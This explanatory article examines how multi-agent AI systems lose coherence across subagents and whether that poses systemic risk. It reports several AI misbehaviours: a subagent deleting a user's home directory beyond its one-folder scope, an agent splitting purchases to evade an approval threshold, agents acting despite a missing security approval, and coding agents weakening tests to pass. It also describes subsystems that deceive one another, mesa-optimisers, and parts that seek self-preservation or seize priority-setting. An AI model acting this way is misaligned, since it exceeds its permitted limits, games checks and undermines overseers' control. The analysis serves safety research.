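# Loss of coherence across the parts of large AI systems as a source of catastrophic or systemic risk

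## What does it mean for a large AI system to lose coherence across its parts?

An AI system loses coherence when each part still works and follows its own instructions, but the information the parts hold, the actions they take and the limits they follow gradually become inconsistent with one another. This has become a practical issue because developers now build many systems that divide a job among several language models (programs that are trained on large amounts of text and produce text and computer commands). Some researchers argue that such systems lose coherence as they grow, and that this could cause serious harm.

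In a hypothetical example, an online shop gives a manager agent three requests for one night: release a new version of the checkout software, reduce the server bill, and keep the old version ready to restore until Monday. The shop has ten servers, with six serving customers and four on standby. The manager splits the work among a tester, a deployer and a cost-cutter, and writes each a short instruction.

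The tester runs its full set of checks on the new version, and everything passes. It also reports that the new version needs all ten servers for the first hour, while it loads the product catalogue into memory, and six after that. The manager tells the deployer that the tests have passed and that it can install the new version. Meanwhile, the cost-cutter, which is instructed to delete anything unused for thirty days, deletes the four standby servers and the stored copy of the old version. At two in the morning, the deployer installs the new version on the six remaining servers, in the right order, and confirms that it has started on each. Six servers are too few for the first hour, so the checkout stops. The deployer follows its procedure for a failed release and tries to restore the old version, but the copy is gone. The shop takes no orders until its staff rebuild the old version by hand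 the next day.

The test results were accurate, the installation followed procedure, and everything the cost-cutter deleted was unused. The manager arguably did its job badly, since it had both the tester's warning and the shop's condition about Monday and passed on neither. But its only fault was failing to connect the information it had received, and checking any one instruction against the shop's request would have revealed nothing false.

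### The basic terms

A subsystem is any part of an AI system that does its own share of the work, whether a module inside one model or one agent among many. An agent is a language model with a role, tools and the ability to act over many steps. A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange messages or share files while working on a task. The release has four subsystems, including the manager, and all four are agents. Most of the evidence so far concerns agents, because researchers can read the messages between agents much more easily than those between modules inside a model.

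Coherence is the degree to which the beliefs, actions and constraints of a system's parts fit together in pursuit of the system's task. Integration is the work of combining what separate parts know and do into one consistent result; in the release, this was the manager's job. Fragmentation is the loss of coherence between parts that each still meet their own local standards. If the tester had invented its results, it would have failed its own standards, and the shop would have had the more familiar problem of a bad tester rather than fragmentation.

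Coherence has an exact meaning for beliefs. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of one component that puts the chance of a Republican win at 0.6 and another that puts the chance of a Democratic win at 0.6. Each figure is reasonable alone, but together they add up to 1.2, and the chances of two mutually exclusive outcomes cannot total more than 1. Actions and limits are harder to score this way, so experiments on them tend to count events, such as how often a system does something its user has forbidden.

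A system can be coherent even if its parts disagree at some stages. A developer may set one agent to criticise another, and their disagreement does no damage if something resolves it before the system acts. Coherence also does not make a system right, since its parts can all share a false belief or a harmful aim.

### How a manager agent delegates

A model's context is the text it takes in before it produces its next words, including the instructions, the conversation so far and the files it has opened. Delegation divides that text among agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes the process in its developer documentation. The main agent writes a prompt and starts a subagent. The subagent starts with a fresh context, and the prompt is the only content the main agent passes down, unless the developer or the model chooses to copy the whole conversation across. The subagent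 returns only its final message, without its searches, tool calls or intermediate results, and the main agent may shorten that message when it writes its own answer. A subagent can also start other subagents, so a limit that the user typed once may have to be preserved through several rewritings before it reaches the agent that acts.

Developers accept this narrowing because models tend to do worse as their context grows, and because separate contexts let several agents search at once. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that a lead agent with subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on the company's internal research test, which used models from 2025. It also describes early failures. Given a prompt as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply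 chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give each subagent an objective, an output format and clear boundaries. It also warned that such systems were then poorly suited to jobs in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, as is the case with the release.

### Four kinds of failure

People use words like "incoherence" and "miscoordination" for at least four different problems. These problems have different causes, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

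Parts can have conflicting goals. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical retailer with one agent that keeps products in stock and another that keeps cash from being tied up in unsold goods. The stock agent orders a three-month reserve. The cash agent delays the orders, the stock agent marks everything as critical, and the cash agent demands a finance chief's approval for anything above $10,000. The stock agent then splits its purchases into lots of $9,999. To end the conflict, somebody has to decide how to trade off stock against cash. Telling the agents more about each other would not end it, because each is already reacting to the other's moves. The release contains a milder conflict, between the cost-cutter's target and the deployer's need for spare servers.

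A system can receive information and never combine it. Reid and colleagues imagine a forecasting agent that predicts a 300% surge in demand for old games consoles and sends the forecast to two other agents. One places huge orders, assuming prices will hold, while the other raises prices by 250%. The goods arrive just as the higher prices drive customers away. A single agent that knew both plans would have seen the problem at once. The same is true of the release, where no agent compared the tester's warning about the first hour with the cost-cutter's list of deletions.

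*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of failure in experiments that asked four models from 2025 for facts such as the publication years of books. In some runs one agent searched the web itself; in others a managing agent passed the questions to executors and saw only their final answers. In one run an executor returned the correct year for a novel, 2016, and the managing agent overruled it in favour of 2022. In another, a website blocked automated visitors, the executor did not report this, and the managing agent kept sending requests that were also blocked. On facts newer than the models' training data, the single agent averaged 75% accuracy and the delegating systems 64% to 66%. The gap nearly vanished on older facts, where the managing agent could judge answers against its own knowledge.

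A handoff can also fail because it is badly timed. *Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (2026) tests agents with specialised roles on office workflows. The agents' recurrent failures include sending requests that lack what the recipient needs and sending requests before the work they depend on exists.

Constraints can get lost when tasks are delegated. The shop said to keep the old version until Monday, but the cost-cutter was told only about unused items. Li, Ma and colleagues call this constraint drift in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026). In one of their examples, an order not to delete anything outside one folder turns into an order to clean up irrelevant files. They stress that a rule can remain in the records after it has stopped affecting what agents do. A rule constrains an agent only if it is present when the agent acts, is tied to the agent's permissions,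 can be checked against what the action would do, and leaves evidence that lets someone reconstruct the decision later.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect. In its leading example, a reviewer finds that a document lacks the security approval it needs before it can leave the company. The handoff note mentions the approval but calls it a formality, and the next agent acknowledges the gap and asks to send the document anyway. When the note left the problem for somebody else to sort out, the rule lost its binding force in 76.7% of cases and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Neither happened when the note carried the original rule unchanged. Restoring the full rule to 64 damaged notes cut the same agent's forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero, which shows that the fault lay in the notes. These figures do not show how often deployed systems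 lose a rule, because the experimenters chose handoffs that would put rules under strain and told the acting agent that a caveat alone need not stop it.

*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to ordinary use, with 600 office tasks and no attacker. In at most 1% of tasks, a single agent took an action that the user had reserved. The rate was 2.7% with one layer of supervising agents and 19.8% with three. The deeper hierarchies also had more agents and more handoffs, so depth alone may not explain the rise. Networks of equal agents without a supervisor stayed below 1%, though they finished fewer tasks.

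A constraint can also get lost within a single agent. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) describes a case where an operator asks an agent for a plan to undo a failed release and forbids it to carry out the plan. Two runs take the same first two steps but diverge on the third, after a shortened record of the work in one run has omitted the prohibition.

The last of the four can occur with only one model, which can act differently from one run to the next on the same prompt because it picks its words partly at random. If the shop had repeated its release with identical instructions, the manager might have copied the tester's warning into the deployer's prompt, and the night might have passed without incident. Researchers measure this through error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between repeated runs rather than from a consistent mistake. Anthropic has found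 that error-incoherence rises when a model reasons for longer than it usually does on a problem. Variation between runs is not itself fragmentation, but it can cause fragmentation when many copies of one model each handle a piece of the same job and settle the same question in different ways.

### Two neighbouring problems

Loss of coherence across a system's parts is different from misbehavior by a single agent. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an AI system misaligned when it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. A misaligned agent would be dangerous whether or not it worked with other agents. Real cases can be hard to classify. Xu and colleagues cite an incident of July 2026 in which a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory.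 The one-folder limit seems to have been lost when the task was passed to the subagent. But OpenAI had warned two weeks earlier that the underlying model could take destructive actions that a task did not call for, so the model might have done the same alone.

Agents can also agree and be wrong. Reid and colleagues describe five fraud-detection agents, all built on one model, that miss the same new trick and report high confidence because none of them disagrees. They also describe a forecasting agent that misreads 10,500 units as 105,000, after which the purchasing, production and transport agents all plan around the wrong number. Both systems are coherent but wrong, and better integration would only have made their agents more consistent in the error. Reid and colleagues draw a lesson for anyone who tests agents singly, and it applies to these systems as well as to the release: "a collection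 of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents".

### Catastrophic risk, systemic risk and the three claims

Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death or lasting loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They report that experts disagree widely on whether this could happen and whether it could go as far as human extinction.

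Here, systemic risk means the chance that a failure spreads through linked systems and makes the whole fail. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) uses the term similarly, for dangers that emerge from interactions among many agents. Bengio and colleagues instead apply it to risks from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society, while the European Union's AI Act ties it to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models.

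Another hypothetical from Reid and colleagues shows how a small difference in the way two agents understand a word could lead to a larger failure. During a power cut, an agent that manages the grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but still fragile. An agent that writes public notices takes the word to mean "repaired" and tells residents to use power as normal. Thousands of appliances switch on at once and the substation fails again, worse than before. The example shows that such a failure is conceivable, but not how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues noted in February 2026 that evidence of multi-agent failures in deployed systems was still limited.

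The worry about large, many-part systems combines three claims that can be true or false independently:

- Large systems tend to fragment. To support this, failures of fit would have to become more common as systems grow, and better models or better organisation would have to fall short of cancelling the trend. The low rates that Xu and colleagues found in networks without a supervisor already suggest that structure counts for something as well as size.
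- Fragmentation can cause great harm. This requires a believable route from events like the failed release to damage that is vast or permanent. It also has to face the opposite worry: a system bent on escaping human control would need to carry out long plans across many steps, and a system whose parts do not fit together should be bad at that.
- Fragmentation is a risk of its own kind. Here the test is whether it calls for explanations or remedies that existing risk taxonomies, with their entries for unreliable, misaligned and badly coordinated AI, do not already supply.

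## Why might parts of one system come to pursue different ends?

A large system can fragment when its parts pursue different goals, as the retailer's stock agent and cash agent did. Here, a part has a goal if its choices reliably push towards some outcome, whether or not it has anything like wishes.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant named the problem of preventing such conflicts "subsystem alignment" in a 2018 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and used the term again in *Embedded Agency* (2019). An agent has to break a problem it does not yet know how to solve into smaller computations, so it can have adversaries among its own parts as well as outside. Subsystem alignment means preventing the parts from working against each other, and preventing any process among them from optimising for an unintended goal.

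### Subgoals, pointers and search

Demski and Garrabrant think subgoals, pointers or search could lead designers to build an agent whose parts work against each other without meaning to.

Splitting a task into subgoals may be the only efficient way to do it. An agent that builds houses needs stairs, so it might start a sub-agent to make them. If the sub-agent cares only about stairs, it has no reason to leave room for a kitchen. It should treat the stairs as part of a house, but teaching it everything about houses would make it a second house-builder, and the split would save no work. The cost-cutter in the shop's release was like the sub-agent that cares only about stairs, because it pursued a smaller bill without regard to what the servers were for.

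A subsystem that cannot represent the whole goal has to pursue a proxy for it, such as a score or the approval of the agent that assigned the work. It is hard to ask a subsystem to do a job without in effect asking it to convince the wider system that it is doing the job. For example, a coding agent told to make every test pass can fix the program or weaken the tests, and either will increase the number of passing tests. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once something optimises for it.

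Demski and Garrabrant think both problems may be fairly easy to solve for parts that people design or that an AI deliberately starts, as long as somebody knows how to delegate goals robustly. Most of today's agent teams consist of such parts, because a developer or a manager agent writes each subagent's instructions.

Keeping the parts of a system directed at the same end is harder when they are produced by search, because nobody writes down the goal that results. Once designers have split a problem as far as they know how, they must rely on trial and error. Machine learning does this by adjusting a model's internal settings towards whatever scores well. If the problem is rich enough, the result may itself be an optimiser, which Demski and Garrabrant call a mesa-optimiser, a term they take from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. For example, a training process that selects for making pizza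 might produce an optimiser whose goals are kneading dough and chopping ingredients.

The new goal must have served the original one in the cases that training checked, or training would not have selected it. It must also be simpler, since there is no point in repeating the whole training search inside the system it produces. It will therefore tend to be a good rule of thumb, which can stop serving the original goal in unfamiliar conditions. In the standard example, evolution selected for reproduction and produced organisms that want many other things.

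Testing alone cannot rule this out, as a toy problem shows. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Some programs of length L print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. The longest such wait, BB(L), is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any computable function. To be certain about an arbitrary program of length L, an observer would have to watch it print BB(L) ones. Averaging over all programs of that length does not help, because there are only exponentially many of them and BB(L) divided by an exponential still outgrows every computable function. This result concerns certainty from outside observation. It does not estimate how often trained models contain such a switch, and the problem would be much easier for an observer who could read the code.

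### A part that misleads another

Demski and Garrabrant also sketch an agent with two subsystems. One forms beliefs and aims only at accuracy, while the other acts and uses those beliefs to track how well it is doing. The second can improve its tracked results by changing the world or by deceiving the first into forming more favorable beliefs. If the second becomes much more capable than the first, deception may be easier.

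They concede that treating the two subsystems as separate agents with their own goals is not very realistic. It is more realistic for a team of language models, whose parts do run separately and whose manager often knows about the work only from its subagents' reports. Even then, the sketch holds only if the acting part's goal is a good report rather than good work. An agent might instead leave something out by mistake, as the executor may have done when it failed to mention the blocked website in Stojanovska and colleagues' experiments.

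This danger depends on the relative capabilities of the parts. A design is robust to scale if it still works, or fails gracefully, when capabilities change. It is robust to scaling up if the system stays well behaved as it gets better at optimising, and robust to scaling down if a weaker version fails safely. It is robust to relative scale if it does not rely on its subsystems being similarly powerful. Generative adversarial networks are not robust to relative scale. One network produces fake images, for example, while another learns to tell them from real ones, and each improves by competing with the other. If one becomes too strong, the other no longer gets a useful training signal.

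Demski and Garrabrant conclude that an agent with intelligent parts should not count on outsmarting them without a strong explanation of why it always can. A developer who upgrades the subagents but keeps the old manager may break this rule without noticing. Every agent might pass its own tests while the manager's checks, which were adequate for the weaker subagents, no longer catch anything.

### Does complexity itself divide a mind?

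A broader argument is that any sufficiently complex system, whether a person, a society or an AI, will be unable to pursue a unified goal because its parts will conflict. It relies on a view of the mind like the one in Kaj Sotala's *Multiagent Models of Mind*, a sequence of essays that describes the brain as a set of subsystems that communicate partly through consciousness. The argument involves several mechanisms, some of which apply to AI better than others.

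Human inconsistency may be partly an adaptation to social life. If a group punishes some trait, a person benefits from suppressing it in public while keeping the desire to express it whenever that is safe. The result looks like two subsystems with opposed aims. An AI whose training rewarded a single goal might have no such incentive, while one trained among competing agents might have an incentive nearly as strong as people's. A chatbot could fall in between if its training rewards acceptable answers to every question, even when the answers contradict each other.

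People also use internal proxies to guide their choices. For example, a sense of control over one's surroundings is usually a useful guide because actual control is useful. But people can increase this feeling without gaining control, for instance by playing games or smoking, which is another case of Goodhart's law, this time within one mind. An AI could have the same problem, since it would plausibly need proxies too. It could not work out from first principles how each small choice serves a distant goal.

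A mind with specialised parts also needs a way to decide which part gets priority and when. Hunger, fatigue and fear do some of this for people. The best priorities depend on the environment, so designers would have to find them largely by trial and error, and practice in a simulation helps only as far as the simulation resembles the world. Suppose an AI gives most of its resources to a nanotechnology subsystem, which keeps refining theoretical details long after they stop mattering. The other parts can stop it only if they can change the priorities, but then each also has a reason to seize the priority-setting mechanism and keep itself in charge.

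This last mechanism requires only scarce resources, specialised parts and a priority-setter inside the system, so it does not depend on a peculiar evolutionary history. Some specialisation seems hard to avoid, because no central point can take in everything a large mind remembers and considers. But one central planner could keep the overall goal and assign narrow tasks to tools that do little planning of their own. Such a system might be less efficient but steadier. A developer can also put the priority-setter outside the system, with fixed budgets and a person who can stop a runaway agent.

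The conclusion that any complex mind must fail is too strong. People and organisations act at odds with their goals quite often, but they largely behave as if they had unified ones. Some people are far more unified than others, and therapy or certain kinds of meditation can increase their unity, so a designer might be able to build in the same effect. What remains is a more modest claim, that unity takes a great deal of trial and error. Evolution has been at it for a very long time and still produces many people whose minds work against them. (Some people also infer that a divided AI would be less likely to take over the world, which needs further premises.)

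Conflict between goals can even be useful. Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, points out that people have many conflicting goals, can do only one thing at a time, and have complex mechanisms for regulating the conflict. Muraven argues that an AI with a similar design may be more stable and safer than one with another goal structure. If so, the main concern is unregulated conflict.

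### Intrasystem goal conflict

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, draws a similar worry from evolutionary theory. In *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), he describes intrasystem goal conflict as a clash between subsystems' interests that distorts how the whole system functions. This conflict erodes what the textbook calls unity of purpose, or alignment at all levels of a system's internal organisation.

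The biological examples depend on natural selection acting on a part separately from the whole. Only mothers pass on mitochondrial genes, so one that leads to more daughters can spread even when it harms the organism's other genes. Gut bacteria help their host digest food, but some multiply at the host's expense after antibiotics kill their competitors. Something similar could happen in AI systems if parts of them spread independently. Hendrycks notes that developers copy code between models and imitate successful designs, and that AIs help create training data for other AIs. But selection cannot act on a subagent that works on one task and then stops, unless the system keeps and reuses the prompts or agents that did well.

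Conflict can also arise without selection, from the way an organisation assigns jobs. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes how the US Department of Agriculture ran a campaign in 2010 urging Americans to eat more cheese, in order to support the dairy industry. At the same time, the Food and Drug Administration was urging them to eat less saturated fat, and so less cheese. The retailer's agents were in the same position. The government and the retailer each had two conflicting aims before they delegated anything. A single official with both duties would have had to choose between them, but delegation let both campaigns go ahead.

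*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* adds that when an AI divides a goal among subagents, the parts may not add up to the whole, so the subagents only approximate the goal even if each does its share. Subagents may also have their own goals, such as self-preservation or influence. The paper compares them to company departments, which have an incentive to preserve themselves and make the rest of the firm depend on them, and which can gain enough power to impair the firm. The textbook compares this to a coup, in which people inside a political system seize it and change its goals. Both comparisons require parts that last long enough to benefit from power and have some means of taking it, so they fit a possible future better than they fit a subagent that searches the web for two minutes and returns a paragraph.

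### When parts with different goals can form one agent

Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, ask when several agents can combine into one without any of them becoming worse off. They represent each agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, and treat the outcomes to which it gives high probability as the ones it favours. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives to that outcome. To combine agents, they raise each agent's probability for an outcome to the power of that agent's weight, multiply the results together, and rescale these products so that they add up to 1 across all outcomes. An agent gains from combining if its expected welfare is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

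Suppose two equally weighted agents both give 80% to outcome A. One gives 19.9% to B and 0.1% to C, and the other gives 0.1% to B and 19.9% to C. The combined agent gives about 97% to A, because each member's 0.1% nearly rules out the other's second choice. Each member's expected welfare rises from about −0.51 to −0.36. With only two possible outcomes, the two members cannot both gain, because the combined probability of each outcome falls between the probabilities they give it. If those probabilities differ at all, at least one member loses.

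Lee and colleagues also prove that some sets of agents can never all gain, whatever weights they receive, and that an agent can gain from joining a group while a subagent inside it loses. Their example is a person whose goals fit those of a productive group but whose desire to sleep does not. Unity among agents therefore does not guarantee unity within each of them. The proofs do not establish how common such cases are. They also depend on treating predictions as preferences. This suits a model that acts by producing likely text, but not a forecaster, who can expect a flood without wanting one.

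### Pressures towards unity

A system with inconsistent preferences can lose money and gain nothing in return. Suppose it will pay a small fee to swap A for B, another to swap B for C, and a third to swap C for A. After three swaps it has what it started with and is three fees poorer, and the cycle can repeat. The retailer would lose money in the same way if its stock agent kept ordering goods and its cash agent kept paying to cancel the orders. According to coherence arguments, which generalise from such cases, an agent is liable to lose things it values if its preferences break the axioms of expected utility theory, a set of rules for consistent choice under uncertainty, and so it has a reason to repair those preferences.

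AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) concludes that the arguments suggest some pressure towards coherence in a system that already pursues goals to a minimal degree, but do not show that advanced AI must be coherent or must pursue goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a similar view against Rohin Shah, who had argued that coherence does not entail goal-directed behaviour because almost any behaviour is consistent with some set of preferences. AI Impacts gives the example of an airline passenger who pays for a round trip and ends up back home, but has lost nothing if they wanted the trip.

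Even if the pressure is real, it may not reach the parts of a divided system. Someone or something has to recognize the loss as a loss to the whole system and be able to change the parts. The retailer's stock agent meets its own goal each time it places an order, and the retailer pays the cancellation fees. The pressure to reconcile the two agents therefore acts on the retailer, who has to notice the fees and trace them to their cause.

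Training could reduce conflict between the parts of a system before it is used. If training rewards the result of the whole system, parts that work against each other lower the score, and training will tend to change them. This works only if the conflict affects the score and the system is used in conditions like those it was trained in. Rewarding each agent for its own results could instead strengthen the conflict.

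Training a model towards one objective does not ensure that it has a single goal. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast*, which considers what a hypothetical future model called Agent-3 might aim at, suggests that the model might weigh several goals against one another or pursue different goals in different contexts. Lee and colleagues consider training that strengthens a helpful persona while keeping the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. They show that if the persona grows by enough, some component that opposes it must grow too, unless training takes weight away from other components that agree with the persona. This result covers small changes to a model and does not establish what heavier retraining would do.

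Organisations are the most familiar evidence that a system can stay united despite internal conflict. Hendrycks cites three disputes at OpenAI: a power struggle in 2017 that led to Elon Musk's exit, disagreements in 2020 after which some staff left to found Anthropic, and the board's attempt to fire Sam Altman in 2023. OpenAI kept building models throughout. Companies and governments have managers, courts and budgets that settle most disputes before they stop the work. Whether AI systems hold together or divide therefore depends on whether they have similar ways to settle disputes, and whether these can still handle the conflicts as the parts grow more capable.

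### Copies of one model

Many teams consist of one model running many times under different instructions. The copies have the same weights, the numbers set by training, so they share any lasting goals that training produced and have much less reason to compete. Evolutionary theory also suggests this. Hendrycks writes that in chains of filamentous bacteria, about one cell in ten kills itself to supply the others with nitrogen, and its genetic information survives because its neighbours are clones. In the model of Lee and colleagues, exact duplicates that combine with one another neither gain nor lose.

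Subgoals and pointers, however, can divide copies of one model as easily as they divide different models. The house-builder and the stair-builder can be one model with two prompts, and the retailer's two agents could conflict even if the same model ran both. Copies can also diverge when their goals vary with context, since copies that see different things may follow different branches of the same rule. Some goals also refer to whoever holds them. If two copies each act to keep themselves running and only one server is left, their interests conflict even though their goals are worded identically. This conflict arises only if training has produced a tendency to preserve the running copy rather than the model as a whole.

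Copies are equally capable, so differences in relative scale are less of a problem among them. But a manager that is a copy of its subagents is no more skilled than they are when it checks their work. *Embedded Agency* also describes the danger that an agent able to call on many copies of itself gains a great deal of computing power, and might use it for a brute-force search whose results satisfy the stated measure but defeat its purpose.

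Struggles over priorities or survival become more plausible the longer copies last, because a copy that stops after one job has little to gain from influence. Anthropic reports that agents can work together efficiently in simple arrangements with clear inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they must treat one another as distinct, long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Long-lived copies would also build up different memories, so they would bring different contexts to the same decision even with identical weights.

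## Can sound parts add up to an inconsistent whole?

The way a system combines its parts' judgments can make it contradict itself, even when the parts share one goal and each reasons correctly.

Suppose the online shop gives three reviewing agents the rule that a release goes ahead if it is both tested and reversible, and otherwise waits. The reviewers disagree about the evidence on one release.

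| | Tested? | Reversible? | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | yes | yes | yes |
| Reviewer B | yes | no | no |
| Reviewer C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reviewer applies the rule correctly to what it believes. Since they disagree, at least one must be wrong about a fact, but each may be reasonable given what it has read. The group, however, votes that the release meets both conditions and also votes not to deploy it, which contradicts the rule. This could cause trouble if other agents rely on different votes. The deployer might hold the release back because of the vote on deployment, while an agent that writes to customers announces it because of the votes on the two conditions.

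Legal scholars first noticed this problem, now known as the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) describes three workers deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety guard. A majority agrees on each of three points: the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss is bearable. But each worker rejects a different one of these points, so all three vote against the guard. The dilemma can also build up over time. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, then in September refuse the cuts elsewhere needed to fund both. A long-running team of AI agents that settles one question at a time could become inconsistent in the same way.

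### The impossibility theorem

Changing the size of the majority or using some other voting formula does not remove the problem. List and Pettit proved that when a group of two or more judges two separate claims and whether both are true, no procedure can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of judgments the members might hold, as long as each member is consistent.
- It treats members equally, so the result does not depend on who holds which view.
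- It treats questions equally. The group's answer to each question depends only on the members' answers to that question, and in the same way for every question.
- It produces a rational result. The group takes a position on every question, never accepts a claim along with its denial, and accepts whatever follows from the claims it has accepted.

The example of the three reviewers shows why. Two reviewers support each of the claims "tested", "reversible" and "not both". A procedure that treats members and questions equally can use only these counts, so it must accept all three claims or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects them, the group must accept that both conditions hold, because it has to take a position on "not both", and so it must also accept "tested", which it has just rejected. The full proof covers groups of any size.

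The problem extends beyond yes-or-no questions. In *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2026) prove a similar result for estimates and other judgments with many possible values, whenever three or more questions are connected in a way that does not reduce to links between pairs. They mention combining the inputs of several AI agents as one application. In their example, three experts forecast a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the two. Each expert's figures are consistent. The median forecasts of €106,000 per worker and 26 million workers imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, but the median GDP forecast is €2,900 billion. Averaging the forecasts also produces a mismatch.

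These theorems apply to systems that pool judgments question by question. In many agent teams, a manager reads the reports and writes a single answer, so these teams already give up equal treatment of members.

### What the ways out cost

The shop could let its reviewers vote only on the premises, "tested" and "reversible", and derive the decision from the results. This always gives a consistent answer when the premises are logically independent. Here the answer is to deploy, even though two of the three reviewers each believe a condition has not been met, which is uncomfortable for a safety check. The shop could instead count only the votes on deployment. That would hold back the release, but the group would have no agreed reason, so the staff would not know what to fix.

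Voting on premises also requires agreement about which questions are the premises. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List, 2009) describes a related procedure that settles questions in order and lets earlier answers constrain later ones. The result can depend on the order, so whoever sets the order can influence the outcome. Members can also manipulate a vote on premises by answering falsely. Reviewer C, who thinks the release is reversible but untested, could block the release by answering "not reversible". An agent has reason to do this only if it cares more about the outcome than about answering honestly.

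Giving one agent authority removes the contradiction if that agent is consistent, but its mistakes can then override the other agents' evidence. A milder version lets that agent decide only when the votes conflict.

A group can also leave some questions open. If it accepts a claim only when more than two thirds of its members do, the reviewers' contradiction cannot occur, because any three majorities of that size share at least one member, who would have to hold contradictory views. In the example, each winning side has exactly two thirds, so the group accepts nothing. That may be fine for a software release, which can wait, but not for a decision that has to be made quickly.

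Finally, the members could talk until their views converge. List and Pettit point out that majority voting by an odd number of members is consistent if the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The group's view is then that of the middle member. But discussion may not produce such a pattern, and it can lose information. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), groups of agents discussed uncontroversial moral cases that a single language model had judged correctly when given all the facts. The groups' final judgments were wrong in 19.2% of cases. They lost facts during the discussions and tended to drift towards positions that the underlying model already favoured.

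### Whether adding reviewers helps

The discursive dilemma can become more or less likely as a group grows. *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies* (List, 2002) calculates how often it would occur if members judged independently. Suppose each member has a 33% chance of agreeing with Reviewer A, 33% with Reviewer B and 33% with Reviewer C, and a 1% chance of rejecting both conditions. The chance of a contradiction is 22% with three members, 62% with 11 and 99.9% with 101. If each member instead has a 55% chance of accepting both conditions and a 20% chance of accepting each one alone, the chance of a contradiction rises from 13% with three members to 30% with 11, then falls to 0.08% with 1,001.

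Whether adding reviewers makes a contradiction more or less likely can depend on how accurate they are. Suppose a release is both tested and reversible, and each reviewer judges the two conditions independently with the same accuracy. As the group grows, a contradiction becomes almost certain if that accuracy is between 50% and about 71%, and vanishingly rare if it is higher. A reviewer who is right 60% of the time on each condition is right about both only 36% of the time, so a large group will accept each condition and still vote against deployment. At 80% accuracy, a reviewer is right about both 64% of the time, so a large group will accept each condition and also vote for deployment.

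Dietrich and List prove more generally that the risk of inconsistency disappears as a group grows if its members are independent and competent on every question. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, because members often share evidence and influences. If some situations mislead everyone, adding members can still make the group more reliable, but its reliability usually levels off below certainty.

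Copies of one model are likely to share many errors. This makes the discursive dilemma less likely, since reviewers who always give the same answers cannot produce it. But it also makes agreement among the copies weaker evidence that they are right, as with the fraud-detection agents that all missed the same trick. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) notes that a majority may not last, since agents may change their answers again after it has formed.

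### The arithmetic of size

A group of n agents contains n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 10 agents have 45 pairs and 100 agents have 4,950. If each pair had an independent 0.1% chance of acting on incompatible assumptions, the chance of at least one clash would be about 4% with 10 agents and over 99% with 100.

A hierarchy reduces the number of links, but information has to travel further. If every agent except the top manager reports to exactly one other, 100 agents need only 99 links. With one top manager, ten middle managers and 89 workers, a message between workers in different branches takes four handoffs. If each handoff preserves a detail 95% of the time, the detail arrives about 81% of the time. Fewer links also do not mean fewer possible conflicts. The shop's cost-cutter and deployer never exchanged a message, but they clashed because both depended on the same servers. Giving agents separate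 files or servers reduces the number of pairs that can clash, while adding messages between them creates more coordination work.

Errors can also build up along a chain of steps, such as actions or handoffs that have to preserve a rule. If 100 independent steps are each 99% reliable, the whole chain succeeds about 37% of the time (0.99^100 ≈ 0.37). If each step is 99.9% reliable, the chain succeeds about 90% of the time.

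Checking can raise the success rate about as much without making the individual steps more reliable. Suppose a manager checks the work after every ten steps and has any failed block redone once. Each block succeeds about 90% of the time on the first try, and with the redos the whole chain succeeds about 91% of the time. This assumes that the manager notices every failure and that the second attempt is independent of the first. If the manager misses half of the failures, the chain's success rate drops to about 58%. If the second attempt always repeats the original mistake, the chain's success rate stays at 37%.

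In a chain without checks, errors with a common cause can do less harm than independent errors, because they can cluster in a few runs. In the extreme case, 1% of runs fail at every step and the other 99% succeed at every step. The 37% figure therefore depends on assuming independent errors and no recovery, and does not predict how a real system will perform.

### The Recursive Coherence Principle

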